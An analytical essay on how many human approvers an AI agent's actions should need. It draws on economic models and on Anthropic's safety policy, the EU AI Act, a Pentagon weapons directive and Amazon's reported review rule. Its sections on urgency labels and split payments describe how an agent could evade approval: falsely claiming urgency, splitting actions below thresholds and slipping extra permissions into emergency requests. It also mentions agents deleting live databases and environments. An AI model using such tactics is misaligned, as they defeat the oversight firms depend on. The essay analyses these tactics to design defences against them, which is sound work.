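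Eicher, Kuenzel and Penalosa compared countries and found that rules on who may declare a state of emergency were among the most important influences on the quality of economic institutions. This is only weak support for any particular rule in a firm, because comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of a rule from the effects of other differences between the countries that adopt it and those that don't.

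One possible safeguard is a vote on the exception. *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* models a government that is tempted to overspend and voters who know whether extra spending is worthwhile. Requiring a supermajority in parliament for any deficit can then work better than either a ban or no limit. But a firm can use this method only if it has time to vote. Two people can confirm that a software release deserves priority this week, but in the time they take to confirm that an attack is urgent, they could have approved the response.

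If the firm accepts the agent's labels, its strict rules protect very little. Suppose ordinary requests need all three approvers and urgent ones need only one. Labelling a bad action as urgent instead of ordinary then raises its chance of passing from 0.8% to 20%. Arbitrum's two thresholds had a similar problem, because the easier route determined how safe the network was.

### Making a false label expensive

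The economists Aidt and Giovannoni (2004), in *Constitutional Rules*, study groups whose members can all see how serious a decision is but can't prove it to a court. The group votes on reforms that help some people and hurt others. Each winner gains w. Each loser loses y if the reform is an ordinary one and a larger amount, z, if it is a critical one. Ideally, an ordinary reform should pass when the share of winners is at least

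y / (y + w),

and a critical one when it is at least

z / (z + w).

If w and y are both 1 and z is 10, these thresholds are 50% and 91%. But the winners will always call a reform ordinary, and the losers will always call it critical. If the group instead uses one threshold for every reform, the best choice is based on the average loss. When one reform in ten is critical, that threshold is 66%. If z is 100, the threshold rises to 92%, and the group blocks most ordinary reforms to guard against a few terrible ones.

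Aidt and Giovannoni consider two ways to do better. The first is a costly switching procedure, in which anyone who objects can pay to have the reform decided under the stricter threshold. The price equals the ordinary loss, y, multiplied by the chance that switching changes the result. At that price, switching is worthwhile only for someone who faces a critical loss. In the example with z at 10, if every level of support is equally likely, the best thresholds are 53% and 86% and the price is 0.34. These thresholds are closer together than the ideal ones because a smaller gap keeps the price down. They compare the procedure to a referendum that people can demand by collecting signatures, where the work of collecting them takes the place of the payment.

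The second way is to give objectors a limited number of vetoes, each of which moves one decision to the stricter threshold. There is no penalty for using a veto, but someone who uses one on an ordinary reform may not have one left for a critical reform. Aidt and Giovannoni (2005) call this a linking scheme in a later version of *Critical Decisions and Constitutional Rules*. As the number of decisions grows, the scheme gets arbitrarily close to the ideal.

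The table shows how much of the gap between a single threshold and the ideal each method closes over 30 decisions.

| Loss from a critical reform, relative to an ordinary one | Share of reforms that are critical | Costly switching | Limited vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 0% | 64% |
| 10 times | 10% | 67% | 76% |
| 10 times | 50% | 8% | 69% |
| 100 times | 10% | 87% | 81% |
| 100 times | 1% | 97% | 83% |

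Costly switching is better when critical decisions are rare and extremely harmful, because people seldom have to switch. Otherwise, limited vetoes are better.

The objectors in this model ask for the stricter rule, whereas an agent that calls its request urgent asks for the easier one, but the same logic applies. Suppose a department gains $200 when an ordinary request is approved early and $50,000 when a real emergency is handled at once. If the firm charges the department $1,000 for each urgent request, its head has no reason to let agents claim urgency for ordinary work but will still want to use the fast route in an emergency.

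The deterrent has to affect someone who cares about it. A long form would discourage a busy employee, but an agent can fill it in within seconds. Charging the department's budget works only if the department head then changes how the agents behave.

In the model, getting past the ordinary rule uses up resources that benefit no one, such as time spent collecting signatures. Aidt and Giovannoni avoid payments between winners and losers partly because it is hard to verify who they are, and partly because only the rich might be able to pay. A firm knows which department made the request, so it can charge that department and pay the ones whose approvers were interrupted. But a department with a large budget could still buy its way past the ordinary rule.

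The firm could also limit the number of urgent requests. Suppose a department's agents make 30 requests a month and each has a 10% chance of being truly urgent. With a limit of three urgent requests a month, the department would need more in 35% of months. A limit of five reduces that share to 7%, but in 82% of months at least one urgent request would be left over, which an agent could use for ordinary work.

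Using up the allowance is more dangerous here than in the model, where people know from the start which decisions will be critical. The firm has to deal with a fourth attack even if it has already had three. Once the allowance is gone, further urgent requests should go to a duty manager who can extend it. An intruder might also use up the allowance by causing false alarms, so the firm should investigate any month when the allowance runs out early.

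### Labels that someone else can check

If nobody knows how harmful a decision is until afterwards, prices and limited vetoes can't reveal the harm beforehand. Aidt and Giovannoni suggest separate thresholds for different policy areas in such cases. A court can't measure how much a reform will hurt people, but it can decide whether the reform takes away their property. Aidt and Giovannoni see bills of rights as lists of subjects on which decisions are especially likely to do serious harm. Separate thresholds are worthwhile if decisions are easy to sort and the categories are a good guide to the harm.

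A firm can likewise replace "Is this urgent?" with checks that its software can run without the agent's help, such as whether the monitoring system has raised an alarm or whether a supplier's offer expires today. To judge whether an action is irreversible, the software can check whether another copy of the records exists or whether a message will leave the firm. An agent has a reason to overstate urgency and understate irreversibility, because both make approval easier.

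Arbitrum uses categories of this kind for its public votes. A proposal that changes the software or the constitution needs higher turnout and takes longer than one that only spends money. Proposers label their own proposals, so voters have to notice any wrong labels, and the constitution advises members to vote against proposals that carry them. A firm's software could compare the agent's label with its own checks and apply the stricter rule when they differ, unless a person decides otherwise.

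The stricter rule is not always the safer one, however. During an attack, a wrongly classified request may wait for three approvers while the intruder copies files. For actions that can be undone, the firm could let the agent act provisionally while a person settles the disagreement. It can also review a sample of urgent requests each month and take away an agent's access to the fast route if too many were not urgent. (A later section covers urgency waivers in current law.)

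### Splitting one action into many

An agent can also avoid a strict rule by dividing a large action into small ones. Suppose the firm requires one approval for payments of up to $1,000 and all three for larger ones, and an agent tries to send $10,000 to a fraudulent supplier. A single payment passes 0.8% of the time, so the firm loses $80 on average. If the agent instead sends ten payments of $1,000, each passes 20% of the time, and the average loss is $2,000. If approvers pass 90% of the smaller payments because they look ordinary, the average loss is $9,000.

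Each part of a divided payment does some harm, but other actions may do harm only when every part is complete, as when an agent deletes both copies of an archive. Refusing one part then prevents the harm. But if an agent divides such an action into ten parts, and each looks harmless enough to pass 90% of the time, all ten pass 35% of the time. If the agent can take each refused part to two more approvers, one after the other, all ten pass 99% of the time.

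Checking each request separately can't detect this. EP-QUORUM's hash, for example, treats ten small payments as ten unrelated actions. An approver who sees only one of them can't know about the rest.

The firm can instead apply its thresholds to running totals. The software would add up everything agents have paid to one supplier, or deleted from one archive, and require three approvals once the total passes the limit. It should count all the firm's agents together, or one agent could stay under the limit by passing part of the work to another. It also needs limits for more than one time period. A limit of $1,000 a week still allows $52,000 a year, so the firm might add a limit of $5,000 a year for any supplier that the three approvers have not reviewed.

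Running totals work only if the software groups the right actions. An agent could pay ten suppliers that share a bank account, or spread deletions over several archives that hold parts of the same survey. The firm can catch some of this by having a person look at a day's small actions together.

Splitting is often good practice, though. If an agent clears out an archive in 20 batches, people can catch a mistake after the first batch and save the other 19. The firm can keep this benefit by having all three approvers judge the whole plan before it starts and having one of them check each batch.

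If the number of urgent requests is limited, an agent with only three left this month may add unrelated changes to a real emergency request, such as giving itself new permissions in a plan to stop an intruder. Approvers with ten minutes to decide are unlikely to examine every item, so the fast route should accept only the steps that the emergency requires and send everything else through the ordinary rule.

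## Should stopping or reversing an action take as many people as starting it?

Stopping or reversing an action usually shouldn't take as many people as starting it. Stopping is often more urgent and less risky than starting, so it can take fewer people. The right number for reversing an action depends on whether the firm wants to try the action out or commit to it. Changing the approval rule itself should take at least as many people as the strictest decision made under it.

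### Four thresholds

A rule such as "3-of-5" normally covers only the decision to start. Suppose an agent proposes to move the imaginary firm's archive to a new system. The firm also has to decide how many people it takes to stop the move halfway, to order the records moved back a month later, and to change the rule so that agents no longer need approval for such moves.

The trade-off between decisiveness and resoluteness is most severe when all four decisions take the same number of people, as when a legislature needs the same votes to repeal a law as to pass it. For example, a firm might receive proposals to add a safeguard for customer data and proposals to remove one. Its five approvers, like those in the earlier examples, independently support 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. Requiring two approvals for every decision lets through nearly all good safeguards, but also 26% of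 bad removals. Requiring four lets through only 0.7% of bad removals, but blocks 8% of good safeguards.

If adding a safeguard takes two approvals and removing one takes four, the firm approves nearly all good safeguards and only 0.7% of bad removals. However, it also approves 26% of pointless safeguards, which are then hard to remove. Each kind of change still involves a trade-off between approving good changes and blocking bad ones, but the firm can strike a different balance for each kind.

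The other three thresholds are only as strong as the one for changing the rule, as in the earlier example of an administrator who can edit the list of approvers.

### Letting one person stop what several started

When an action goes wrong, often only one person notices. Suppose each of the five approvers has a 30% chance of checking an agent's work in progress. An approver who checks wants to stop 90% of harmful actions and, by mistake, 20% of good ones.

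| People needed to stop an action | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 27% |
| 2 | 41% | 3% |
| 3 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2% | under 0.01% |

A firm that needs four people to start an action and four to stop it would almost never stop one in time. If 99% of actions are good, letting one person stop them is better than requiring two when the harm prevented is more than about 60 times the cost of a mistaken stop. For example, if a mistaken stop wastes $200 of work, letting one person stop actions is better when a harmful action would typically do more than about $12,000 of damage.

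A pause also lets the firm decide once it knows more, since people can usually resume the action later. It also restores one of the informal checks that a firm loses when agents replace employees.

### When a stop does harm

Some actions are most dangerous when half finished. If someone stops the archive move in the middle, some records may be in the old system, some in the new one and some in neither. The agent could instead finish the current batch before stopping, which takes longer but leaves every record in a known place. In other cases, stopping removes a protection, as when ending a network cut-off reconnects the intruder. The firm should therefore decide who may stop an action based on whether stopping or continuing is safer.

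Anyone who can stop an action for good has a veto over it. Under a 3-of-5 rule where any one approver can stop the action, a project that runs for weeks continues only if all five people tolerate it, which makes the rule almost as strict as 5-of-5. An approver who lost the vote can halt the project and ask for a favour in return for letting it continue.

The firm can keep most of the benefit by limiting what one person's stop does. For example, the stop could lapse after an hour unless a second person confirms it, each person could stop a given action only once, and any three approvers could restart the action sooner. A holdout could then delay the others by an hour at most. Each stop should also cover only one action, or an intruder who steals one approver's account could shut down the whole firm.

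Making an action easy to stop doesn't help much if the action is very quick. The agent that destroyed PocketOS's database took nine seconds. To prevent a deletion that fast, a firm has to rely on the number of people who must approve it before it starts.

### Why a measure that is hard to end may never begin

A high threshold for ending a measure can prevent people from starting it. *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) models two people who must both agree to any change. A measure they adopt stays in force until both agree to end it, even as circumstances change. The more reluctant person decides whether a measure starts, but once it is in force, the keener one decides whether it ends. The reluctant person foresees this loss of influence and may refuse a measure that would help both today. Austen-Smith and colleagues credit this part of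 the argument to Dziuda and Loeper (2016).

Suppose the firm faces a month of payment fraud, followed by eleven quiet months. Its agents propose to hold large payments for a manual check, and the heads of finance and sales must both agree to start or end the check. The heads could also adopt a clumsy version of the check that costs each of them $3,000 more a month. The table shows each version's monthly value to each head, in thousands of dollars.

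| | Finance, during fraud | Sales, during fraud | Finance, quiet month | Sales, quiet month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good version | +10 | +4 | +2 | −6 |
| Clumsy version | +7 | +1 | −1 | −9 |

The head of sales refuses the good version. She would gain $4,000 from it in the first month but lose $62,000 over the year, because the head of finance likes it even in quiet months and would never agree to end it. Both heads accept the clumsy version, because the head of finance will also want to end it once the fraud stops (assuming the only choice then is to keep it or end it). They gain $7,000 and $1,000 instead of nothing.

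Austen-Smith and colleagues extend the earlier result by showing that people may choose a measure that is worse in every circumstance because its faults make it easier to repeal, and that having this option can make all the veto players better off. The inefficient choice helps only when they disagree moderately. If finance valued the good version at −1 in quiet months, the two heads would agree to end it and would not need the clumsy one. If finance valued it at +5, she would want to keep even the clumsy version, and sales would refuse both. The inefficient choice is also more attractive when conditions change often, since people then expect to want to repeal the measure soon.

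Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest this may help explain why governments regulate pollution through technical standards when most economists would prefer a tax. They quote a conservative commentator, Jim Manzi, who said a carbon tax would most likely be "a one-way door". They also cite evidence that when governments repair public finances, spending cuts outlast tax increases. That fits the theory if spending cuts are the more efficient remedy, but economists still dispute whether they are.

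A firm can avoid the clumsy version by requiring fewer approvals to end the good one. If the head of sales could end the check alone, she would accept it, gain $4,000 in the month of fraud and then end it, while finance would gain $10,000. An expiry date would have the same effect, because continuing the check would then need both heads' agreement. Easy exits suit temporary measures and trials, but they would ruin a promise to customers, who value it because the firm cannot easily drop it.

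### Which rules survive a vote on themselves

Some approval rules would not last if the approvers used them to vote on the rule itself. Any three approvers who prefer the same alternative could replace a 3-of-5 rule. Replacing a 5-of-5 rule would take all five, so one objector could block the change. Strict rules therefore tend to last whether or not they work well.

Messner and Polborn (2004) study such votes in *Voting on Majority Rules*. In their model, people of different ages vote on reforms that cost money now and bring benefits later. Older people have less time to enjoy the benefits, so they support fewer reforms. Today's voters know they will be older at future votes, so a majority of them may choose a supermajority rule for those votes.

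The same thing can happen among department heads who will leave the firm. Suppose five heads have one, two, three, four and five years left, and each year a newcomer with five years left replaces the one who leaves. Every year, an agent proposes a new system that costs each head's budget between $0 and $5,000 upfront and returns $1,000 for each year she stays. A head with three years left votes for any system that costs up to $3,000.

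Systems costing up to $3,000 pass under a 3-of-5 rule, but only those costing up to $2,000 pass under 4-of-5. The heads with two, three and four years left would do better with 4-of-5 from next year, because they will soon have too little time to recover the cost of the more expensive systems. The other two are indifferent, one because she will have left and the other because her gains and losses cancel out. Three heads would therefore vote to replace the 3-of-5 rule, which is enough to change it under that rule. The 4-of-5 rule would stay in place, because only the head with two years left would prefer 5-of-5 and nobody would prefer a looser rule.

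Yet 3-of-5 is the better rule for the group. The average head has three years left, so systems that cost up to $3,000 are worthwhile on average, even without counting the benefits to later heads. An approval rule that has lasted for years may have survived because of the approvers' career plans, so a firm should not take its age as evidence that it works.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI developers' safety commitments are a public test of resoluteness, because a company that makes such a promise can usually withdraw it. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy implied that the company would pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up.

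Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the exception originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment but kept the protections already in place.

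Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board must therefore hear the Trust's views, but the Trust cannot block a change.

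The Trust has more power over one decision made under the policy. The chief executive and the officer normally approve the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it is going ahead. If the case for going ahead depends largely on risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. But on a plain reading of the policy, the board could remove this requirement after consulting the Trust, without needing its approval, so removing the requirement would be easier than meeting it. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by 26 May 2026, which shows that the company can revise its rule readily, though not that the revisions weakened it.

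Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February change. The danger thresholds were hard to apply. Because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could not strongly claim they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous. More powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for later models, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

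The policy says stopping might do harm because, if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. A commenter, RogerDearnaley, gives an illustration in which things would go well 80% of the time in the company's hands but 60% in a rival's, so stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The argument is valid, but the numbers come from people with a stake in the answer. Every developer may believe that it is the careful one, in which case none would stop.

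Williams and Freund report another justification, similar to the problem Austen-Smith and colleagues describe. If the company had declared that a model had reached a higher danger level, it would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had a reason not to declare it. People may be reluctant to admit that a commitment applies when it is expensive to honour.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended responding flexibly rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the old policy had never bound the company very tightly, because it included a way out.

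*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic cannot. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, says such policies had the more modest aim of making developers work urgently on safeguards. The prospect of embarrassment if they fell short would be enough for that. This is a fair defence of the policy as a management tool, but it does little for people who had relied on the promise to pause.

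Williams and Freund take a middle position. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have warned the world far more strongly than admitting high risk in a report. But they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they had already doubted that it would pause. They suggest that it could have added other commitments without much burden, such as requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

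The company withdrew the promise after about two years and five months, before reaching the capability levels that would have tested it most. One case cannot show how such promises fare in general, but it does show that a company may withdraw a promise when its view of its own interests changes, if nobody else has to agree.

Anthropic still says it will delay development as needed if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its main competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds.

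### A delayed training run and a 14-day wait

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted two delays that did not depend on its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), presents them among several first steps. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the longer delay. The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). No safety incident prompted the decision.

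The other delay is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains each model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

Amodei writes that the company hopes to formalize these steps over time, and calls the 14-day wait an experiment. This suggests that the people who adopted the steps can also drop them, without the board vote needed to change the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company may have adopted them partly because they are easy to drop, as the work on repeal would predict. Amodei would like the law to make every developer wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

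The critics mostly object that the delays are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models remain before the company loses control, a 14-day wait for each would gain the world 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay regardless of what its rivals do.

Modelling gives even smaller estimates for the training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues. If the company kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026),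 in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model from the same group and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little by waiting, since they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. All these figures for the wait assume that the company keeps to it every time, so the expected delay is shorter if the company might abandon the experiment.

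Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether the company is keeping its commitment. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether the training delay is just the normal gap between training runs, and another replies that an employee would probably speak out about a fake pause. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could check a 14-day wait fairly easily if the company lets them see which models its researchers use. Being seen to break a commitment would harm the company, but the evaluators could not stop it from doing so.

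In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei also writes that governments should be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees, though he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is weak. Developers would still decide when to start, but an agency could stop them, and no company's board could repeal that power.

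## What do laws, standards and organisations require now?

Few laws or company policies set how many people must approve an AI system's action. Those that do usually require one or two, and the strictest requires three. None of the four rules in the table comes with a reason for its number. Other guidance ties human approval to how large or permanent the harm could be, but mostly leaves the number to each organisation.

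| Rule | Who must approve | What needs approval | Ways around it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people | Acting on a remote biometric identification | Police, migration, border and asylum authorities may be exempt | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Three officials, at each of two stages | Developing an autonomous weapon, then putting it into use | Exemptions for some defensive weapons, and a waiver for urgent military need | 2023 version, with an update ordered in June 2026 |
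| Amazon's reported rule for AI-assisted code | One senior engineer | Changes by junior and mid-level engineers | None reported | Amazon denies that the rule exists |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's Risk Reports | The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust | In force |

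### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a shop's cameras with a list of banned customers. According to the text reproduced by the compliance site Blue Note Logic, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

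This rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law that postponed many of the Act's duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of systems.

The Act's preamble says that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. This justifies extra checking but doesn't explain why there should be two checkers rather than three. The preamble also allows the person operating the system to be one of the two.

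Article 14(5) sets how many people must confirm a match, but not how many may be asked. Suppose each checker independently accepts 20% of false matches, as in the earlier examples. If the same two people check every match, 4% of the false ones pass. But the article does not make one person's refusal final. If a company could keep asking until any two of its ten checkers accepted a match, 62% of the false ones would pass.

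Two checkers are right for only some uses. If 90% of matches are correct, a second checker is worthwhile once acting on a false match does more than about 5 times as much harm as ignoring a correct one, and a third is worthwhile above about 23 times. If better software makes 99% of matches correct, these thresholds rise to about 56 and 250 times, so the right number of checkers may change as the software improves.

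Wrongly asking a customer to leave a shop might fall within that range, while a wrongful arrest could well be above it. Yet the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception does not depend on urgency, so a country could use it even for a search through old footage that could wait a week for a second opinion.

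The word "separately" is the closest any of the four rules comes to requiring independent judgement. It may not achieve much alone, since the Sydney hospital's policy also told nurses to check separately and they almost never did. According to the preamble, automatically logging each person's verification can be enough. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match even if one had already told the other what to expect.

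### Three officials for an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three officials must all approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters use, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must all approve it.

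At the development stage, the officials judge a design and a set of plans. They check, for example, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, and that the department has a plan for testing it realistically. Before the weapon enters use, they judge the results of those tests and whether engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. Delaying the second decision is sensible because the test results give the officials important information they didn't have at the first.

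They approve a type of weapon, though, not each attack, so a weapon in service can strike without anyone approving the particular target. The approval has no end date, but the department must repeat the review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially.

The three officials have different jobs, which probably makes them more independent than three managers from one department. But they all serve under the same president, who can replace them, and rely on the same working group to help them consider a weapon. The group includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists, so it should notice more than any one office would, but if it overlooks something, all three officials may overlook it too. The directive also has all three verify the same seven conditions, whereas Betts and Waxman proposed giving each official a separate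 question for nuclear orders.

The directive does not cover cyberweapons or unarmed systems, so an AI agent that attacks an enemy's computer network needs none of these approvals, though other rules may apply to it.

### How urgency gets around the three

One exemption from the senior review covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers. It applies only if the weapon targets objects, not people, and one operator can step in and stop it. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship could qualify. Nobody has time to gather three officials in such a case, and these conditions limit the danger.

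The waiver is much broader. In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements. The directive does not define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require the three officials to confirm the decision afterwards. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the waiver as part of the rule in March 2026.

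A waiver needs agreement from two people instead of three, and one of them can be the most willing of the four officials. Suppose each of the five people involved would independently approve a bad weapon 20% of the time, like the approvers in earlier examples. Three reviewers would all approve it 0.8% of the time. At least one of the four officials would favour a waiver 59% of the time, and the deputy secretary would agree in a fifth of those cases, so a bad weapon would get a waiver about 12% of the time. The real figure should be lower if the deputy secretary demands proof that the need is urgent.

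Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the waivers when it revised the directive. Outsiders have had little evidence of how often anyone uses them. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense points out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that every weapon that did had received a waiver.

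Congress has since required the department to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. The committees are told after the decision and cannot veto the waiver, but an official who has to write down a reason may be slower to call something urgent.

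### Who can change the weapons rule

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discussed what it should contain. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but it is unclear whether the department met it. The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but does not specify whether to keep the requirement that three officials approve each weapon.

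The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It allows agency heads to make exceptions for no more than a year at a time. The 2023 directive sets no time limit on waivers for weapons.

The deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 directive, and the same office grants waivers from the review. The review is therefore not a very resolute commitment, because the official who can exempt one weapon may also be able to change the requirement for all weapons.

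A Senate committee's draft defence bill, finished in June 2026, would write the department's existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress passed the bill, the department could no longer drop the review without new legislation.

The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban is stricter than any approval threshold, because no number of officials could authorise an AI system to make that decision. The draft would still let the armed forces use AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate Senate bill would forbid.

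### One senior engineer for AI-assisted code

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. The article describes an internal email and briefing obtained by the Financial Times, and the briefing linked a series of incidents to such changes. Amazon's shopping site failed several times in one week in March 2026. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, one failure lasted six hours and stopped millions of customers from checking out, seeing prices or using their accounts.

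Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. So it is uncertain whether Amazon ever adopted the rule, but the reported version is still a useful example because other firms could easily adopt something like it.

Under that version, approval depends on who made a change and whether AI helped, not on what the change could damage. A junior engineer would need the same approval to correct a spelling mistake as to alter the payment system, while a senior engineer could alter the payment system alone. It also relies on engineers to admit that they used AI, and an engineer in a hurry has a reason not to.

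Where AI helps with nearly every change, the rule would cover nearly all of them. If one senior engineer approves work for six colleagues who each make ten changes a day, she has eight minutes for each change and no time for her own work. A firm could use those hours better by letting automated tests approve the trivial changes and asking two senior engineers to examine the dangerous ones.

A second code reviewer might also have missed the problem. Wharton reports that Amazon said the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, and a reviewer who trusted the same information would probably have approved the change.

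A rule about code would also not necessarily cover what agents do directly. Tech Brew (2026) cites an earlier Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage of the company's cloud service in December by deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon blamed people, not the agent. Whoever was at fault, a rule requiring approval before anyone deleted part of a live system would have addressed the danger more directly than a rule about who wrote the code.

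### Approving a new model

Two people normally approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, the chief executive and an employee who presumably answers to the chief executive. The employee may therefore be unlikely to veto a report that the chief executive supports.

The policy adds the board and the Trust when the case for going ahead rests largely on what other developers would do anyway. The company has a strong interest in believing that argument, so it makes sense to require approval from people with different interests. But the extra approvals do not depend on whether the company could reverse its decision. A rule based on reversibility would require more approvals for releasing a model's files to the public, because a developer cannot recall files that people have downloaded but can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

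### Guidance based on risk

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the world's main economies. It published draft advice, which is not law, for financial firms that use AI on 10 June 2026 (FSB, 2026). The FSB accepted comments until 22 July, and Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* reports that the final version was due later in the year. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards against the risks of AI, including agents.

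*Execution Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Infrastructure* (2026), a response from 11/11 AI, a company that sells controls for AI agents, quotes the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB thinks it is impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as firms use more agents, and warns that an agent's actions may be difficult or impossible to reverse. It suggests keeping agents away from payment systems unless a person carries out the payment.

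That suggestion requires at least one human but doesn't give a number. 11/11 AI adds that the FSB recommends dual authorisation for payments above certain values, which would mean two approvers. It paraphrases the recommendation without quoting it and doesn't give the values.

A threshold based on value fits the theory better than one based on who started the request. It lets a bank pay a $40 refund with little checking and focus its staff on large transfers, and software can compare an amount with a limit without relying on the agent. But an agent could split a large payment into small ones, so the bank would also need to track running totals. Monetary value is also a poor guide to actions other than payments, such as deleting the only copy of important records, because those records may have no price.

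In *Response to Consultation*, Erik P proposes rules based on reversibility. For the most dangerous uses, such as large financial systems and critical infrastructure, a person would have to take part in irreversible decisions. Minor, reversible actions would need only basic checks. This is one individual's proposal, with no trial to support it, and it does not specify how many people should approve an irreversible action.

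Its most useful part covers what happens when the permission-checking software fails. Financial and irreversible actions would stop. Minor reversible actions could continue under a recent permission until it expired. A machine would disable its powerful moving parts but keep its sensors and communications running, because a sudden complete shutdown could be dangerous. 11/11 AI would instead block every action that its software cannot authorise, as the EP-QUORUM draft does. That protects an archive from deletion, but could prevent an agent from disconnecting an intruder.

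### Urgency, permanence and the choice of number

Existing rules deal with urgency more often than with irreversibility, and none of the four in the table combines the two. The weapons directive allows a waiver of the review for urgent need, even if the result can't be undone. If the imaginary firm copied that waiver, an agent could delete the archive just by persuading two managers that the deletion was urgent. The firm would do better to allow waivers for cutting off the network, which it can reconnect, but not for deletions. If a deletion is urgent, the firm can require a copy first.

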